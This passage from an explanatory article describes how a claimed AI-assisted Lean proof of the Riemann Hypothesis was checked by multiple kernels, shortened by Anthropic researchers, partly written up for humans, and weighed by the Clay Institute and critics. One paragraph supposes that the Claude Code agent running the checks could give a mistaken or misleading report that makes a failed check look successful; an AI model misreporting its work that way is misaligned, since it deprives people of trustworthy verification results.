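The version of Lean also matters. Alpöge's code uses Lean 4.33.1, which predates the release that fixed the three September bugs. Compiling the code and replaying it through that version's kernel would therefore be weak protection against a proof designed to exploit one of them. The list of axioms rules out the shortcut in the Trail of Bits example, which would have appeared as a fourth axiom. For the other faults, running newer and independent checkers on the export gives better evidence. When Sutherland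 last updated his page on 20 November, comparator was still running with Lean 4.36.0, and the official kernel had not finished checking the export. According to the communities' statement, the kernel later accepted it.

Rubinstein repeated the main checks using the files Alpöge had published, and finished on 21 November. He also scanned all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. The proof checker nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the five theorems depend on and found no errors.

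Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, an AI agent based on the same family of models that had helped to find the proof. A mistaken or misleading report from the agent could in principle have made a failed check look like a success. But Sutherland published logs, the exported proof, and digital fingerprints of the files, and Rubinstein published his scripts and a dated record of the problems he met. People who did not trust either report could repeat the work, and many did.

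Repeating the check takes computing resources that are modest for an institution, though not for a household. The export is a 7.7-gigabyte download that unpacks to about 62 gigabytes, and con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it. An agent that accepts only what it has verified for itself can therefore accept the Riemann Hypothesis without relying on Alpöge, Claude or the people who first checked the proof. It must still rely on the checker, the computer running it, and its own reading of the statement.

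### A proof 220 times shorter

Brian Conrey, an expert on the hypothesis, told AFP when he first saw the announcement that the argument looked seriously complicated and that there would be simpler ways to do it, according to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026). Five days after that announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a new Lean proof that establishes all five theorems in far fewer lines. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and another edition, meant to be more readable, has about 300,000.

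Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day. All 794 modules compiled, and the theorems again depended only on the three standard axioms. He then ran comparator in its strictest mode. It confirmed that the five theorems matched the challenge file, and six kernels accepted the proof: two versions of Lean's own kernel, nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron. The run took five hours. Rubinstein's computers did not allow comparator to use its sandbox, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

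The new proof rewrites the old one, so it is not an independent argument for the hypothesis, but it does add some evidence. If the original had exploited an obscure bug, a version with less than half a per cent of the lines might well have lost the part that did so, and the checkers would then have rejected the new proof.

Shortening the proof also brings it closer to a length people could study. At 40 lines to a page, the compact edition would still fill about 1,900 pages, far more than most mathematical papers. Lean code written for brevity is also hard to read.

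A conventional account of the argument was still incomplete at the end of November. Rubinstein's 265-page draft, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, covers the original hypothesis in the style of classical number theory. It derives the hypothesis from three ingredients:

- The main one is an inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes.
- The other two are estimates for Dirichlet characters, which are repeating patterns of complex numbers used to define Dirichlet L-functions. The draft proves these from published theorems.

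The draft reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and lists what remains to be written. A reader of the draft alone would know that the Riemann Hypothesis follows from certain other claims, but would have to rely on the Lean proof for those claims. The draft does work through the simplest case of the construction in full, which may help mathematicians see where the main inequality comes from.

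### Does anyone understand it yet?

By early December, people were much more confident in the theorem than they were in their understanding of its proof. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told the BBC that the news was exciting but that people did not yet fully understand the proof. It adds that mathematicians had not yet verified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution with as much confidence.

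The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, one of its seven prize problems, but it had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) state that it does not accept solutions sent to it directly. NTV explains that a solution must first appear in a refereed journal and then withstand two years of scrutiny.

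These requirements follow the traditional view of proof as something that a community comes to accept. A journal referee would normally try to follow the argument, and nobody can do that with 17 million lines of code. The institute could treat the checkers' result as verification or wait for an exposition that people can read. Its choice will affect how much weight a machine-checked proof carries on its own.

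HuffPost Greece's *Μαθηματικός έλυσε με το ΑΙ την άλυτη από αιώνες υπόθεση Riemann* reported on a second proof announced that week, a human-made proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis published by Alessandro Masullo. No computer had yet verified it. Readers can look for the ideas in it, but until someone has checked every step, they have much less reason to believe its conclusion than that of the first proof.

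Some critics deny that the AI-assisted proof counts as mathematics. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which might be a fine feat of engineering but would not be mountaineering. The comparison applies if the purpose is to explain why the zeros lie where they do, but it matters less to someone who wants to use the result. Mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann Hypothesis holds, then …", and they can now drop the condition whether or not they understand Alpöge's argument.

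To adapt the argument to a new problem, mathematicians need to know which steps depend on special properties of the zeta function, as well as that the checker accepted the proof. The Lean code contains every step, so they can change an assumption and see where the proof stops compiling. To explain why it stops there, they still have to understand that step.
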